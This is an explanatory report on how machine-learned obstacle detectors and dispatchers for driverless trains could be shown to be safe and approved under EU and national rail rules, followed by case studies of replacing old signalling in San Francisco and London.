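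Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that fog can affect every camera at once. They expect at least one channel to detect that its images no longer contain recognisable shapes and report a fault, which stops the train. This is plausible for dense fog. Thin fog is probably more dangerous, because it can hide a person in a grey coat further down the line while the rails remain visible and the images still look usable. Low sun and a dirty windscreen could cause similar problems.

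A statistical test has been proposed for other shared causes of failure. An algorithm finds the pixels that were essential to each channel's decision, and the test checks whether the two sets are related. If they are, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure. This would catch two channels that evaluate images in the same way. But finding no relation does not show that the channels' misses are unrelated, because two channels that rely on different parts of a person can still both fail when the whole person is in shadow.

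Another test looks for kinds of obstacle that the network has never learned to recognise. Engineers first sort the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes. They then draw random obstacle images from a large database until an unknown class of a given size would very probably have turned up. If the unknown class makes up one obstacle in 10,000, about 30,000 draws give a 95% chance of finding it. The test needs about as many images as a direct test for a miss rate of one in 10,000, and it cannot find an obstacle that is missing from the database.

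Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and laser scanners to the design. These work on different principles from a camera, so they are less likely to fail for the same reason, though someone still has to measure how often they fail together. More channels also mean more false alarms. If each of six channels wrongly reports an obstacle once a day, the train makes up to six unnecessary stops a day.

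The existing standards don't permit this argument anyway. EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection against random hardware faults, but a network's blind spots are systematic, like programming errors. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore turn to UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, which allows for faults left by imperfect training. Two of them had earlier helped evaluate a train control design against UL 4600, and made the qualitative judgement that certification was feasible for driverless metro and freight trains on open lines. UL 4600 sets no numerical targets like those for SILs, so the target of 10⁻⁷ comes from separate research, which justified it partly by the small number of people a freight train puts at risk.

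### Conventional software that checks the learned part

A railway can also put conventional software between the learned component and the brakes. KI-LOK, another German research project, tried this for trains moving around a yard, where a camera has to read shunting signs. Three of these signs show two semicircles and differ only in the angle. The sign means stop at 0 degrees and allows the train to pass at 45 or 90 degrees.

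*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) presents a prototype checker for a neural network that reads train signs. The checker receives the image, the sign's position and the type of sign the network recognised. It cuts out that part of the image, looks for two separate shapes of similar size and angle, and compares their angle with the one expected for that type of sign. If the angles don't match, it rejects the detection. The checker has no learned parameters and is small enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods, although nobody had yet verified the prototype.

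Roßbach and Leuschel tested the checker on 28,283 images, which they generated by pasting distorted pictures of signs onto views from train cabs. Three versions of the network each made between 3,545 and 5,944 false detections without the checker, and between zero and three with it. But the share of real signs found fell from 52–61% to 47–52%, because the checker sometimes rejects a correct detection. It also can't recover a sign that the network missed, since it examines only the places where the network has already found something.

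In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues connected such a network and checker to a formal model of the train's steering, written in B. They added a "safety shield", a rule based on a map of the yard. If the train reaches a place where the map shows a signal and the network has reported none, the train stops. The shield also ignores signals the network reports where the map shows none. They ran 500 simulations of each combination, using images from videos of a real track.

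| Safety shield | Checker | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (model units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% | 6 |
| No | Yes | 63.2% | 221 |
| Yes | No | 82.8% | 248 |
| Yes | Yes | 63.0% | 217 |
| Yes | Yes, except for stop signals | 80.4% | 247 |

The 100% in the first row is worthless, because in every run the train stopped almost at once for a stop signal that didn't exist. In the fourth row, adding the checker to the shield raised the share of dangerous runs from 17% to 37%. In one type of failure, the network first read a signal correctly as "proceed", which satisfied the shield. The signal then changed to stop, the checker wrongly rejected the new reading, and the train carried on. When Gruteser and colleagues exempted stop signals from checking, most of the harm disappeared.

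Even the best combination that let the train move was dangerous in about one run in six, partly because the network was poor. A better network would improve all these figures, but conventional software would still check the reading of signals much more easily than the detection of people. The shield works because signals stand in known places, and the checker works because a sign has a shape that engineers can define. There is no map of where trespassers will stand and no short rule for what they look like.

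### Arguing from the data and the training

A supplier can base its safety argument on how it made the component instead of checking each output. The safe.trAIn project listed 22 "AI safety concerns", which are problems specific to AI that could make a system less safe, such as inaccurate labels, unrepresentative data and lack of robustness. For each concern, the engineers set requirements that evidence can either meet or fail. If the evidence deals with every concern, the supplier claims that the component is safe enough for its task.

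*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) shows how this works for a network that marks which pixels in an image belong to the track. The labels come first, because people can disagree about what counts as track. One annotator may mark only the metal rails, while another marks everything between and around them. The supplier therefore writes a guideline, tests the annotators on it and has an inspector check a set share of their work.

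To find out how much the remaining labelling mistakes matter, engineers train the same network twice, once on correct labels and once on labels they deliberately corrupted. They then compare the two versions' scores on a correctly labelled test set. The network passes if the scores differ by less than a chosen threshold.

A suitable score is intersection over union, the number of pixels that both the network and the label mark as track, divided by the number that at least one of them marks. If each marks 1,000 pixels and they agree on 900, the score is 900 ÷ 1,100, or about 0.82. To test robustness, the engineers alter images to imitate darkness, dust or raindrops on the lens, and require a minimum score in each condition. If they use artificial images, they compare the network's scores on real and artificial ones. They also compare its internal activity, because the network could process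 the two kinds of image differently and still score similarly on both.

Schnitzer and colleagues leave a team of safety, AI and railway experts to set the thresholds. They acknowledge that it may be unclear how a component's score affects the safety of the whole train. An average score of 0.9 could mean slightly ragged edges in every image, or perfect results in nine images out of ten and total failure in the other. The second case is far more dangerous, but the average is the same. No formula converts such a score into a number of missed obstacles per hour.

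Zeller and Schnitzer, who both work at Siemens, found suitable methods for most of the 22 concerns. They could not demonstrate that the project had dealt with four of them:

- artificial images that differ from real ones in ways that matter
- rare and awkward situations
- uncertainty, including the need for a reliable way to monitor it in service, which the project did not address
- changes in the incoming data over time

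Artificial images and awkward situations are among the most important concerns. Suppliers need artificial images because real ones of people in front of trains are scarce, and awkward situations are where a human driver's judgement would be most useful. Zeller and Schnitzer set aside a further concern, that the obstacles themselves might change, because a human "will not evolve during the lifetime of a regional train". That is true of the human body, but people's clothes and the vehicles they drive onto level crossings do change.

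Thomas and Conrad describe how engineers can make the evidence more specific by dividing the operating conditions into many small sets, such as a person in dark clothing on a curve at dusk, and giving each set its own requirement, training images and tests. This restores part of the missing link between requirement and component, but the number of sets grows quickly. Ten kinds of obstacle, five kinds of light, five kinds of weather and four distances make 1,000 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of obstacles in each combination, testers need about 300 images per combination, or 300,000 in all, with no misses.

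Thomas and Conrad expect such measures to give a learned component basic integrity, or perhaps a low SIL. For anything higher, they would add redundancy, checking or monitoring around it, which brings back the problems of those methods. An assessor can use safe.trAIn's method to reject a badly made detector, but it is much harder to see how the method alone could justify approving one for a driverless train.

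### Why a learned dispatcher is easier to accept

A learned dispatcher might decide which train goes first through a junction, or how long to hold a train at a platform. Unlike an obstacle detector, it works alongside safety systems that have their own information, and the interlocking rejects its unsafe requests just as it would reject a human dispatcher's. The supplier has to prove only that the dispatcher can't bypass the interlocking or train protection, not that its decisions are always right.

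The assessor should still check one part of the older safety case. The tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour at the crossover rested on the assumption that only one wrong permission in ten would end in a collision. A dispatcher that packs trains more tightly could raise this to one in two. The collision rate would then be

10⁻⁸ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

which is five times what the railway had decided to tolerate, although the interlocking is as reliable as before.

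Passengers can also be harmed without a collision. The interlocking treats a stationary train as safe, even if it is in a hot tunnel with 1,000 people on board. If they are stuck there long enough, some may force the doors and walk along the track. Crowds can also build up quickly at stations. If 6,000 passengers arrive at a station every hour, a 20-minute gap between trains leaves 2,000 people on the platform.

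Engineers can limit these dangers with conventional rules. One rule might keep a train at a station until the next platform is about to become free, and another might return control to a person when a train has stood between stations for more than a few minutes. Such rules can conflict, since keeping trains out of a tunnel may leave too many people on the platforms. The staff also need enough practice to take over a disrupted railway at short notice. But engineers can write these rules down and test them, and someone usually has time to intervene after a mistake by the dispatcher, unlike when a train at full speed is approaching a person on the track.

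### A trial in the Netherlands

Between June and September 2025, the Dutch railway NS ran a converted passenger train on a busy line between Hengelo and Enschede without a person driving it. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026), written for Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, reports 49 automatic runs covering about 392 km in 9 hours and 45 minutes. The train carried no passengers, but a safety driver, a test supervisor and a test leader were on board. In some tests, a remote driver in Utrecht, 116 km away, was also ready to take over.

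The train drove itself between yards and platforms, stopped at the right places and coupled to other trains. After a difficult first week, it ran automatically for a full day. The safety driver had to step in several times, for example when the train lost track of its position or failed to restart after a station stop. Early in the trial, the driver also intervened as the train approached obstacles.

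The train detected obstacles with a neural network and a pair of cameras. It stopped for anything on the track or within half a metre of it, and slowed for anything up to 1.5 metres away. Braakman and colleagues report no missed obstacles during the test runs. Most false alarms came from people standing behind the safety line on a platform and from trains on the next track where the line curved.

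The "no missed obstacles" result covers very few hard cases. To test the response to a person, the researchers used a mannequin in a reflective vest, in a yard, at 20 km/h, by day and in dry weather. They ran this test at least ten times. Ten successes in ten runs show only, at 95% confidence, that the detector misses no more than 26% of such mannequins. The network also missed some distant or crowded objects in a separate set of 600 images. Those images came from the same trial as the training images, so they give little idea of how it would perform on another line.

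Range was a bigger problem than accuracy. The cameras detected people consistently at up to 50 metres, and trains and buffer stops at up to 70. A second set of sensors, with a laser scanner and a zoom camera, added about 20 metres, but the researchers left it out of the moving tests because it was less reliable. They calculated that the train needs 50 metres to stop from 34 km/h and 247 metres from 80 km/h, allowing one second before the brakes respond. On the same assumptions, it needs about 580 metres from 125 km/h, the line's maximum speed. The automatic runs reached 125 km/h and passed three level crossings. For much of the journey, the train could not have stopped in time after detecting a person on the track, so protection depended on the crossing equipment and the safety driver.

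The researchers left out night running and deliberately caused equipment failures, and they encountered no snow or severe weather. The results come closest to supporting slow movements of empty trains in a yard, where a train at 20 km/h can stop within 20 metres.

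## Who must approve an AI-controlled train, and which changes need fresh approval?

NS ran its Dutch trial with an empty train and a safety driver. A railway needs approval as well as safety evidence to carry passengers without a driver, and it may need fresh approval when it changes the software. On main lines in the European Union, the railway itself first decides whether a change is significant enough to need independent assessment. A public authority then authorises new trains and signalling, and some upgrades. Metros follow national rules. The EU's AI Act currently adds almost no direct duties for either kind of railway.

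### The railway makes the first decision

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* sets out how the risk of a change to a railway must be assessed. It applies to whoever proposes the change, usually a train operator, an infrastructure manager or a manufacturer. It covers operational and organisational changes as well as technical ones, so a railway that withdraws its drivers must follow the same procedure as one that installs new software.

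If a change has no effect on safety, the proposer can skip the procedure. If it does have an effect, and the country has no rule of its own, the proposer uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is significant. There are six criteria:

- the worst credible result if the system fails, allowing for safety barriers outside it
- how new the change is, to the industry or to this railway
- how complex it is
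- whether the railway can monitor it in service and intervene
- whether the railway can go back to the old system
- how much it adds to recent changes that were too small to count as significant

The last criterion makes it harder for a railway to split a large change into many small ones. The criterion could matter a lot for a learned component that a supplier retrains every few months.

The criteria have no weights or thresholds, so two competent railways could classify the same update differently. If a railway decides that a change is significant, it must carry out a full risk assessment and have an independent body check it. Otherwise, it only has to keep documents justifying its decision, so a railway with a deadline to meet has a reason to classify a change as not significant. The railway must summarise these decisions in its annual safety report, and the national safety authority supervises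 how it applies the regulation, but by then the change may already be in service.

### Three ways to accept a risk

For a significant change, the proposer lists the hazards and shows that the risk from each is acceptable. Regulation 402/2013 offers three ways to do this:

- **Codes of practice.** The proposer follows written rules that the railway industry widely recognises and that control the hazard. The risk then counts as acceptable without further analysis.
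- **A reference system.** The proposer compares the system with a similar one that has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval. The two must have similar functions and interfaces and work in similar conditions.
- **Explicit risk estimation.** The proposer estimates how often the hazard will cause harm and how bad the harm will be, in numbers or in words, and compares the result with a criterion based on law.

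The proposer chooses the safety assessment method, and the assessor may not impose a different one. Conventional train protection can usually rely on the CENELEC standards, because they are well established.

A learned obstacle detector is hard to justify under any of the three. EN 50716 offers no guidance on using AI, and a supplier would have to persuade the assessor to accept a less established standard, such as UL 4600. No known driverless main-line passenger service uses a learned detector, so the supplier has no reference system for comparison. The remaining option is explicit estimation. A 2015 amendment to the regulation defined the failure rates that EPSF cites, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ per hour, and current detectors are unlikely to meet them on their own. The regulation doesn't prohibit learned components, but it gives railways a strong reason to start with slow trains on closed tracks.

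### What the assessor and the authority can do

The independent assessor, called an assessment body in the regulation, checks how the proposer carried out the risk assessment and whether the results are sound. It must be accredited or officially recognised. The proposer normally appoints it, and it can be part of the proposer's organisation if it is independent enough.

The assessor has no veto, because the proposer decides what to do about the assessor's conclusions. The proposer records its reasons where it disagrees, and signs a declaration that it has all identified hazards under control. When the national safety authority authorises the train or signalling, it must accept this declaration, and may ask for more checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk.

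An authority can't require further tests until it has demonstrated a risk. This prevents authorities from repeating work that a competent assessor has already done, which is reasonable for an interlocking but less suitable for a learned component. For example, if an authority suspects that a detector's training images include too few people in dark clothing, it may need further tests to demonstrate the risk.

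The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/797* (2016), on the interoperability of railways, governs authorisation. The EU Agency for Railways authorises trains that will run in several countries. For a train that stays in one country, the applicant can choose the national authority instead. National authorities also authorise trackside signalling. An upgraded train needs a new authorisation if the change may reduce its overall safety, if it takes certain parameters outside the accepted range, or if the EU's technical specifications require one. These conditions differ from the six criteria, so a significant change does not always need a new authorisation.

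### Metros and national regulators

The directive is meant to help trains and equipment work across national networks, and metro trains rarely leave their own network. It therefore excludes metros, trams and separate local networks, as EUR-Lex's *An interoperable EU rail system* explains. The EU's railway safety directive also excludes metros, so Regulation 402/2013 doesn't apply to them.

In France, the prefect, who represents the state locally, authorises a metro based on a safety file that an approved independent body has examined. The new system must be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to existing ones. In Germany, technical supervisory authorities in the federal states approve metros under a national regulation. A supplier may therefore need separate approvals for the same CBTC product in Paris and Munich, although it can reuse much of the evidence.

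Britain has kept its own version of Regulation 402/2013 since leaving the EU. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) authorises new main-line trains and infrastructure, and certifies the companies that run railways, including London Underground. When a metro operator makes a change that brings significant new risks, it must have an independent competent person verify the change. The ORR supervises this process but does not approve every project itself. In the United States, the Federal Transit Administration sets national rules, a state agency oversees each metro, and the metro normally certifies that its new system is safe.

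In India, a government inspector called the Commissioner of Railway Safety must clear a line. The Indian Express reported in July 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Commissioner had cleared Kolkata's Green Line for driverless trains. A metro spokesman said it was still testing its internal capabilities and would not start immediately. An outside official who can refuse approval is a stronger safeguard than a declaration signed by the operator, if the official has the expertise to question the software.

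China's Ministry of Transport issued a trial code of practice for fully automated urban rail lines in January 2025, when the country had opened 50 such lines in 21 cities. According to People's Daily's *China issues trial code of practice for fully automated urban rail systems*, the ministry said recent incidents had shown weaknesses in safety management and in coordination between technical disciplines. The article does not identify the incidents, so it is unclear whether control software played a part. The code covers compatibility between systems, safety checks and quality control from design through to trial operation. It also sets requirements for existing automated lines and upgraded conventional lines that fall short of the code.

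The Chinese code encourages cities to explore obstacle detection and remote control of trains. As a result, metros may adopt more machine-learned components before regulators have agreed on how to assess them.

### What the AI Act requires on the main line

The AI Act has detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, covering matters such as training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. A system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a third-party assessment. It can also be high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III.

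Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists Directive 2016/797 as number 17, in Section B. Under Article 2(2), most of the AI Act does not apply to products in that section. In the amended wording, given in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the articles that still apply directly are Article 6(1), which classifies the system; Article 60a, on testing in real conditions; and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws or contain final provisions. A learned obstacle detector on a main-line train could therefore be high-risk without its supplier having to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

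These requirements are supposed to apply to railways through rail law. Under *Article 106* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which has applied since 27 July 2026, the Commission must take them into account when it adopts certain new rail rules on AI safety components, but it has no deadline for adopting any.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made a firmer commitment for machinery. It moved machinery into Section B but also required the Commission to add corresponding AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. It did not require the Commission to do the same for rail.

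Article 60a, the Omnibus's most practical change for railways, lets a member state allow real-world tests of high-risk AI once the state has adopted a framework for them. The tester must agree a plan with the responsible authority and still comply with rail law.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software used only for punctuality or efficiency does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A learned dispatcher might or might not qualify, since its mistakes are unlikely to cause a collision but could leave a crowded train stuck in a tunnel. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the comparable example of an AI system meant to make a gas appliance more efficient, which counts as a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide.

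### The gap for metros

Metro control falls outside both routes to high-risk status. Directive 2016/797 excludes metros, and the European Commission confirms in its draft guidelines that the AI Act does not extend the listed laws to new products. Other laws on the list may cover individual parts, such as radio equipment. But under the Omnibus, a third-party assessment does not count towards high-risk status if a product needs it solely because of risks that do not affect health and safety, such as radio interference.

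Annex III covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not list railways, and the European Commission describes the list as exhaustive and interprets road traffic as traffic on surface roads. Oddly, this means a learned system that watches a metro track for people is not high-risk, while a system that adjusts traffic lights to the flow of cars is high-risk if the country has designated its operator as critical. A tool that translates conversations between a road control centre and drivers is also high-risk.

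These guidelines could still change. The Commission issued the draft on 19 May 2026, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Act itself leaves rail out of Annex III, and the Omnibus did not change that.

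A metro still needs national safety approval, but there are no common European minimum requirements for things like its training data and records. Main-line passengers don't have that protection yet either, although Article 106 gives the Commission a way to provide it. For metros, the EU would have to change the Act's lists or the laws they refer to, unless national authorities set requirements of their own.

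### "Substantial modification" and "pre-determined change"

The AI Act separately requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. A change made after the system reaches the market or enters service is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

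A pre-determined change is one that the provider specified at the original assessment and described in the technical documentation. If a system continues to learn in service, such changes do not count as substantial modifications. For example, a provider might state that a detector will keep learning from images of the same line, and set limits within which its performance may vary. Changes within those limits would not need a new assessment. Using the detector at 120 km/h would probably need one if the original assessment covered only 40 km/h.

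EPSF wants the model frozen before it enters service, so it would not continue to learn. The supplier could still plan periodic retraining in the original assessment, and that retraining would then not count as a substantial modification.

The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification, in Article 3, and its duty to reassess a modified system, in Article 43, do not bind railways. Article 2(2) does not apply either of them to main-line rail, and metro control isn't classed as high-risk. Future rail rules need not adopt this test either, because Article 106 refers only to the requirements for the system itself, which are in a different part of the Act. Railways could become subject to the Act's standards for training data but keep their own six criteria for deciding when a retrained model needs assessment.

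### Four changes under the EU rules

Suppose a main-line railway in the EU is considering four changes, and that the obstacle detector is for driverless trains on an open line. The ratings below are rough judgements on five of the six criteria. They leave out the sixth because it depends on what else the railway has changed recently.

| | Corrected speed table | Bug fix in train protection | Retrained obstacle detector | New supplier's system |
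|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst credible failure | Derailment | Collision | Train hits a person or vehicle | Collision |
| Novelty | None | Low | High | High for this railway |
| Complexity | Low | Depends on the fix | High | High |
| Monitoring | Easy | Moderate | Hard, as a missed obstacle raises no alarm | Moderate |
| Going back | Easy, but restores the error | Easy, but restores the bug | Easy | Hard once the old equipment is gone |

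Suppose the speed table in a train protection system allows 80 km/h on a curve where the limit should be 60, and an engineer corrects the figure. The railway would probably classify the change as not significant, record why and proceed, and it is unlikely to need a new authorisation. It would still have to check the new data, because a typing error could turn 60 into 160. If a new survey led the railway to change 300 limits at once, the case for independent assessment would be much stronger.

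The railway should normally treat a bug fix to the safety logic of train protection as a significant change, even if it affects only a few lines of code, because no other system backs up train protection. If established standards cover all the hazards, the procedure is shorter but still includes independent assessment. The fix needs a new authorisation if it may reduce overall safety. Even a fix meant to improve safety can introduce a new fault, so the railway should ask the authority before assuming that no new authorisation is needed. Until the fix is ready, the railway has to control the known fault in some other way, such as by lowering speeds.

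Retraining the detector is a significant change even if the program around the model stays unchanged. The railway can use the old version as its reference system, since it does the same job on the same line, but only if that version has already proved acceptably safe in use. The railway must also show that the new version is at least as safe wherever the two differ, which requires extensive new testing because retraining can change the response to any image. The train will probably need a new authorisation too, because its overall safety may have fallen. If the detector only advised a driver who was also watching the track, the driver would count as an outside barrier, and the railway might reasonably judge the change not significant.

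For **the new supplier's system**, the railway needs a full risk assessment, an independent assessor and, in practice, authorisation for the new equipment. It may be able to reuse an earlier assessment. If an assessor has already accepted the system elsewhere under Regulation 402/2013, a second assessor must not question the first assessor's report, provided that the functions, operating conditions, environment and criteria for accepting risk are equivalent. A colder climate or a busier timetable could mean that they are not.

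## When is a working control system replaced, and how is the changeover made?

Railways put off replacing a control system that works, because a new supplier's system means a full risk assessment, new authorisation and years of disruption. They usually replace it when keeping it costs almost as much as a new one, or when a line needs more trains than the old system can handle. Most then change over in stages, because a busy line can rarely close for months.

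### Why replace a system that works?

Spare parts are often hard to get. *Modernizing Signals* (2026), a plan from New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority, reports that 24% of the subway's signalling is overdue for replacement and that some of its components are no longer made. Signal faults delay more New York trains than any other kind of equipment fault.

The expertise needed to maintain an old system can also disappear. San Francisco loads the control software for its Market Street subway from 5¼-inch floppy disks every morning and needs programmers with out-of-date skills to maintain it, according to Trains' *San Francisco Muni to replace floppy-disk train control system* (2024).

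Other railways replace their control systems mainly to gain capacity. Toronto's Line 2 runs on signalling from the 1960s and carries up to 23,400 passengers an hour. In *Hitachi Digital Signalling to Enable up to 40% Capacity Increase* (2026), the supplier, Hitachi Rail, says CBTC will raise that to as many as 33,000. Toronto awarded the contract in July 2026 and expects to finish in 2037, according to CityNews' *TTC awards contract for major Line 2 signalling overhaul* (2026).

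Ageing equipment usually causes delays before it makes a railway less safe, because a failed sensor normally stops trains. But staff then have to move the trains on spoken orders, so frequent failures still add some danger.

Security is a weaker reason for replacement than it first appears. Old software may have no defence against an intruder, but an attacker can't easily reach a computer that loads its program from a floppy disk and has no outside connection. A modern replacement has better defences, but it also gives an attacker more ways in, including radio.

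The argument for keeping an old control system is that years of service have exposed many of its faults, and staff know how to handle them. A replacement brings unfamiliar faults, sometimes dangerous ones, as the 2019 collision in Hong Kong showed. The argument is weaker when the railway buys different trains or changes the timetable, because the old system must then work in new conditions.

### Keep, refurbish, emulate or replace

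| Option | What the railway changes | What this solves | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Only parts that break | Nothing, but it avoids a changeover | Fewer parts and experts each year |
| Refurbish | Worn cables, sensors and power supplies | Failures caused by wear | The old computers, software and capacity |
| Emulate | The computer, which imitates the old one and runs the old program | Obsolete computers | The old capacity, and a program that few people understand |
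| Replace | Equipment, software and track data | Potentially all of the above | New faults, and the risk of changing over |

Emulation is harder than it seems, even though it keeps the same program and looks like the cheapest way to modernise. In *Why Brownfield Re-signalling Projects always require a Transition State*, a paper for the Institution of Railway Signal Engineers, Terry helps to explain why. He divides a signalling system into three layers: the core equipment and its operating system, the railway's signalling rules, and the data for a particular track layout. Changes to an inner layer tend to affect the layers outside it. If engineers replace an interlocking's computer but keep its data, they must do a lot of analysis to show that they haven't accidentally changed its logic.

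Timing is one way the program's behaviour could change. Suppose an old program waits for the points to settle by counting to 100,000, which takes its processor two seconds. A processor 100 times faster would finish in a fiftieth of a second, and the program might read the position of the points while they were still moving. The emulator therefore has to reproduce the old computer's speed as well as its instructions, so the safety case has to cover the emulator too.

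An emulator can also leave more important problems unfixed. San Francisco could probably replace its floppy drives with a small device that imitates them, but the subway would still have the same worn cables and the same limit on the number of trains.

### San Francisco: when keeping costs nearly as much

The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) runs Muni Metro, a light rail network where computers control the trains in the subway and drivers operate them by sight on the streets. Its old floppy-disk control system was meant to last 20 to 25 years from 1998, according to midian182 in *Goodbye, floppies*. But SFMTA's *Train Control Upgrade Project (Phase 1)* (2025), an application for state funding, dates the system to the early 1980s. The 1998 date is probably right for the floppy-disk system, because SFMTA's project page describes the technology as 30 years old.

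In 2019 and 2020 the agency compared the cost of maintaining the old system with that of installing CBTC. It found that CBTC would cost only about 10% more up front, and expected it to be cheaper over its lifetime. The agency had a reason to present replacement favourably, because it was applying for money, and its application does not include the calculation. Even so, the comparison illustrates that keeping an old system also costs money.

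SFMTA puts the total cost at $700 million. Tom's Hardware's *San Francisco will spend $212 million to bid 5.25-inch floppy disks goodbye* describes all but Hitachi Rail's $212 million contract as money for other maintenance, such as replacing fragile cables. SFMTA's own breakdown assigns the whole sum to the replacement:

| Stage | Planned dates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Project development | January 2021 to January 2025 | $22m |
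| Phase 0 | January 2025 to May 2026 | $107m |
| Phase 1, first street section | November 2026 to July 2028 | $155m |
| Phase 2, subways | September 2027 to February 2030 | $175m |
| Phases 3 to 7, other streets | May 2028 to July 2034 | $241m |

Hitachi will receive a further $114 million for support after the project ends, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

The order of the phases is sensible because the first street section has no automatic train control. If the new system fails there, drivers can go back to driving on sight, as they do today. SFMTA hopes to find problems on the street before it changes the subway, which all seven lines use. But street tests can't cover everything that matters in a tunnel, and the phases overlap by ten months, so the agency will commit to some of the subway work before it has the full street results.

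SFMTA expects trains through the Market Street subway to rise from 30 an hour to 40, which it calls a 20% increase but is actually 33%. The floppy disks will probably stay in use until about 2030.

### London: fifteen stages and a moving finish date

London's Four Lines Modernisation covers the Circle, District, Hammersmith & City and Metropolitan lines, which share much of their track. They include the world's oldest underground railway, opened in 1863, and the signal cabin at Edgware Road dated from 1926. The new system is communications-based train control with automatic train operation, and a driver stays in the cab.

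Transport for London (TfL) first hired Bombardier for the signalling in 2011. It ended that contract in December 2013 because the work was "simply not progressing", Railway Gazette reported. In July 2015 TfL appointed Thales, whose signalling business Hitachi Rail later bought.

TfL's *Modernisation of the District, Metropolitan, Circle and Hammersmith & City lines* (2015) set a budget of £5,412 million for the programme, of which £2,268 million was for train control and the rest mostly for new trains. TfL ruled out doing nothing, because the old equipment would need heavy spending anyway. It compared the programme with the minimum work needed to keep the lines safe and reliable, and estimated benefits of £4.70 for every pound of net cost.

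That estimate assumed that the last of 15 sections would go live in January 2022. TfL's *London Underground Four Lines Modernisation Programme* (2024) moved the date to 2026 and attributed the delay to complex software, limited opportunities to close the line, and the pandemic. The delay matters because the signalling was due to provide three-quarters of the benefits. At the British government's usual discount rate of 3.5% a year, a benefit that arrives five years late is worth about 16% less, before counting any extra cost. TfL raised the budget in 2021 and 2022 and sought more in 2024, but kept the latest sum confidential.

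By March 2023 the new system covered 62 stations, including all of the Circle and Hammersmith & City lines. The section from Finchley Road to Preston Road and Neasden depot followed in mid-2025 (TfL, 2025, *Strategic Milestones for the Financial Year 2025/26*). Trains now cover that stretch a minute faster (Feilden, 2026, *This London tube line is officially the fastest*). But a finish in 2026 now looks unlikely. TfL postponed work planned for 13 June 2026 because of late technical problems, and was reviewing the new date and the programme's next steps (Roberts, 2026, *Transport in London monitor*).

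London has also kept some of its old signalling. In 2021 TfL decided not to replace it on the District line's western branches, where it can still run the planned 16 trains an hour. TfL continued the replacement on the Metropolitan line, where the signalling is older and costs more to maintain. By 2024 it had installed most of the new trackside equipment there, so cancelling would have saved little. That is a fair reason to continue, since the decision should depend on the remaining cost rather than past spending, but it also shows how hard it is to stop a replacement once the equipment is installed.

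### Three ways to change over

A railway can switch the whole line to the new system at once. This avoids temporary boundaries between the old and new systems, but every train, driver and controller has to be ready on the same day. Terry estimates that a change of this size typically needs a closure of three months or more.

The changeover can be made **zone by zone**, as in London. Each zone is small enough to switch over in a weekend, but control of each train has to pass from the old system to the new one at a boundary. Before a train crosses, the new system must have located it exactly and given it permission to proceed, and the old system must have stopped controlling it. If any of these steps fails, the train should stop at the boundary. When the next zone opens, the boundary moves, and engineers have to test the handover again at the new location.

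A railway can instead **use both systems at once**. Some railways fit trains with equipment for both, so that one train can run in old and new zones. Others leave the old signals beside the track for trains that lack the new equipment. TfL chose signals for the tracks shared with the Piccadilly line, whose trains it decided not to convert. Engineering trains have to cross the same zones, so TfL had fitted the new equipment to 29 battery locomotives by June 2024.

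Fitting both systems gives a railway a fallback, but it can be expensive. New York's early CBTC projects renewed the old signals while installing the new system. The MTA says that committing fully to CBTC has cut the cost per mile by more than a third and quadrupled the pace. However, a line with fewer old signals has less to fall back on when the new system fails.

### Why the in-between railway needs its own design

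Terry's main argument is that a working railway cannot change from the old system to the new one overnight. Engineers may be able to swap the equipment in a weekend, but they can't also change the operating rules, the timetable, and the habits of drivers, controllers and maintainers in that time. The railway will therefore spend months or years between the two systems. Terry calls this a transition state, and wants engineers to design it as carefully as the final system.

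The changeover should be designed from the point of view of the people who work with it. A driver may see a new signal under a cover, next to the old one that still applies. A controller may see on the screen a junction that trains cannot use yet. A maintainer may find two sets of equipment on the same power supply, and could disconnect the wrong one.

Railways often manage the remaining dangers with temporary rules, such as a lower speed limit at a boundary. Terry warns that such rules are hard to judge in advance, because they depend on training that nobody has received yet.

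He also asks how many stages a railway should use. Every stage has fixed costs for closures, training and safety evidence. Fewer stages mean bigger changes, which are more likely to go wrong. A simple formula, which is not Terry's, shows the trade-off. If each stage costs F, and a single big change carries an expected loss of R from things going wrong, suppose that splitting it into n equal stages reduces the total loss to R/n. The total cost is then

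C = nF + R/n

which is lowest when n = √(R/F). With F at £5 million and R at £80 million, the best number is four stages, at £40 million. One stage would cost £85 million and eight would cost £50 million. Terry adds a limit: no stage may carry more risk than the organisation can tolerate, even if a bigger stage would be cheaper on average. He is writing about the risk to the project, such as a line that fails to reopen on Monday. The standards for safety risk apply separately at every stage.

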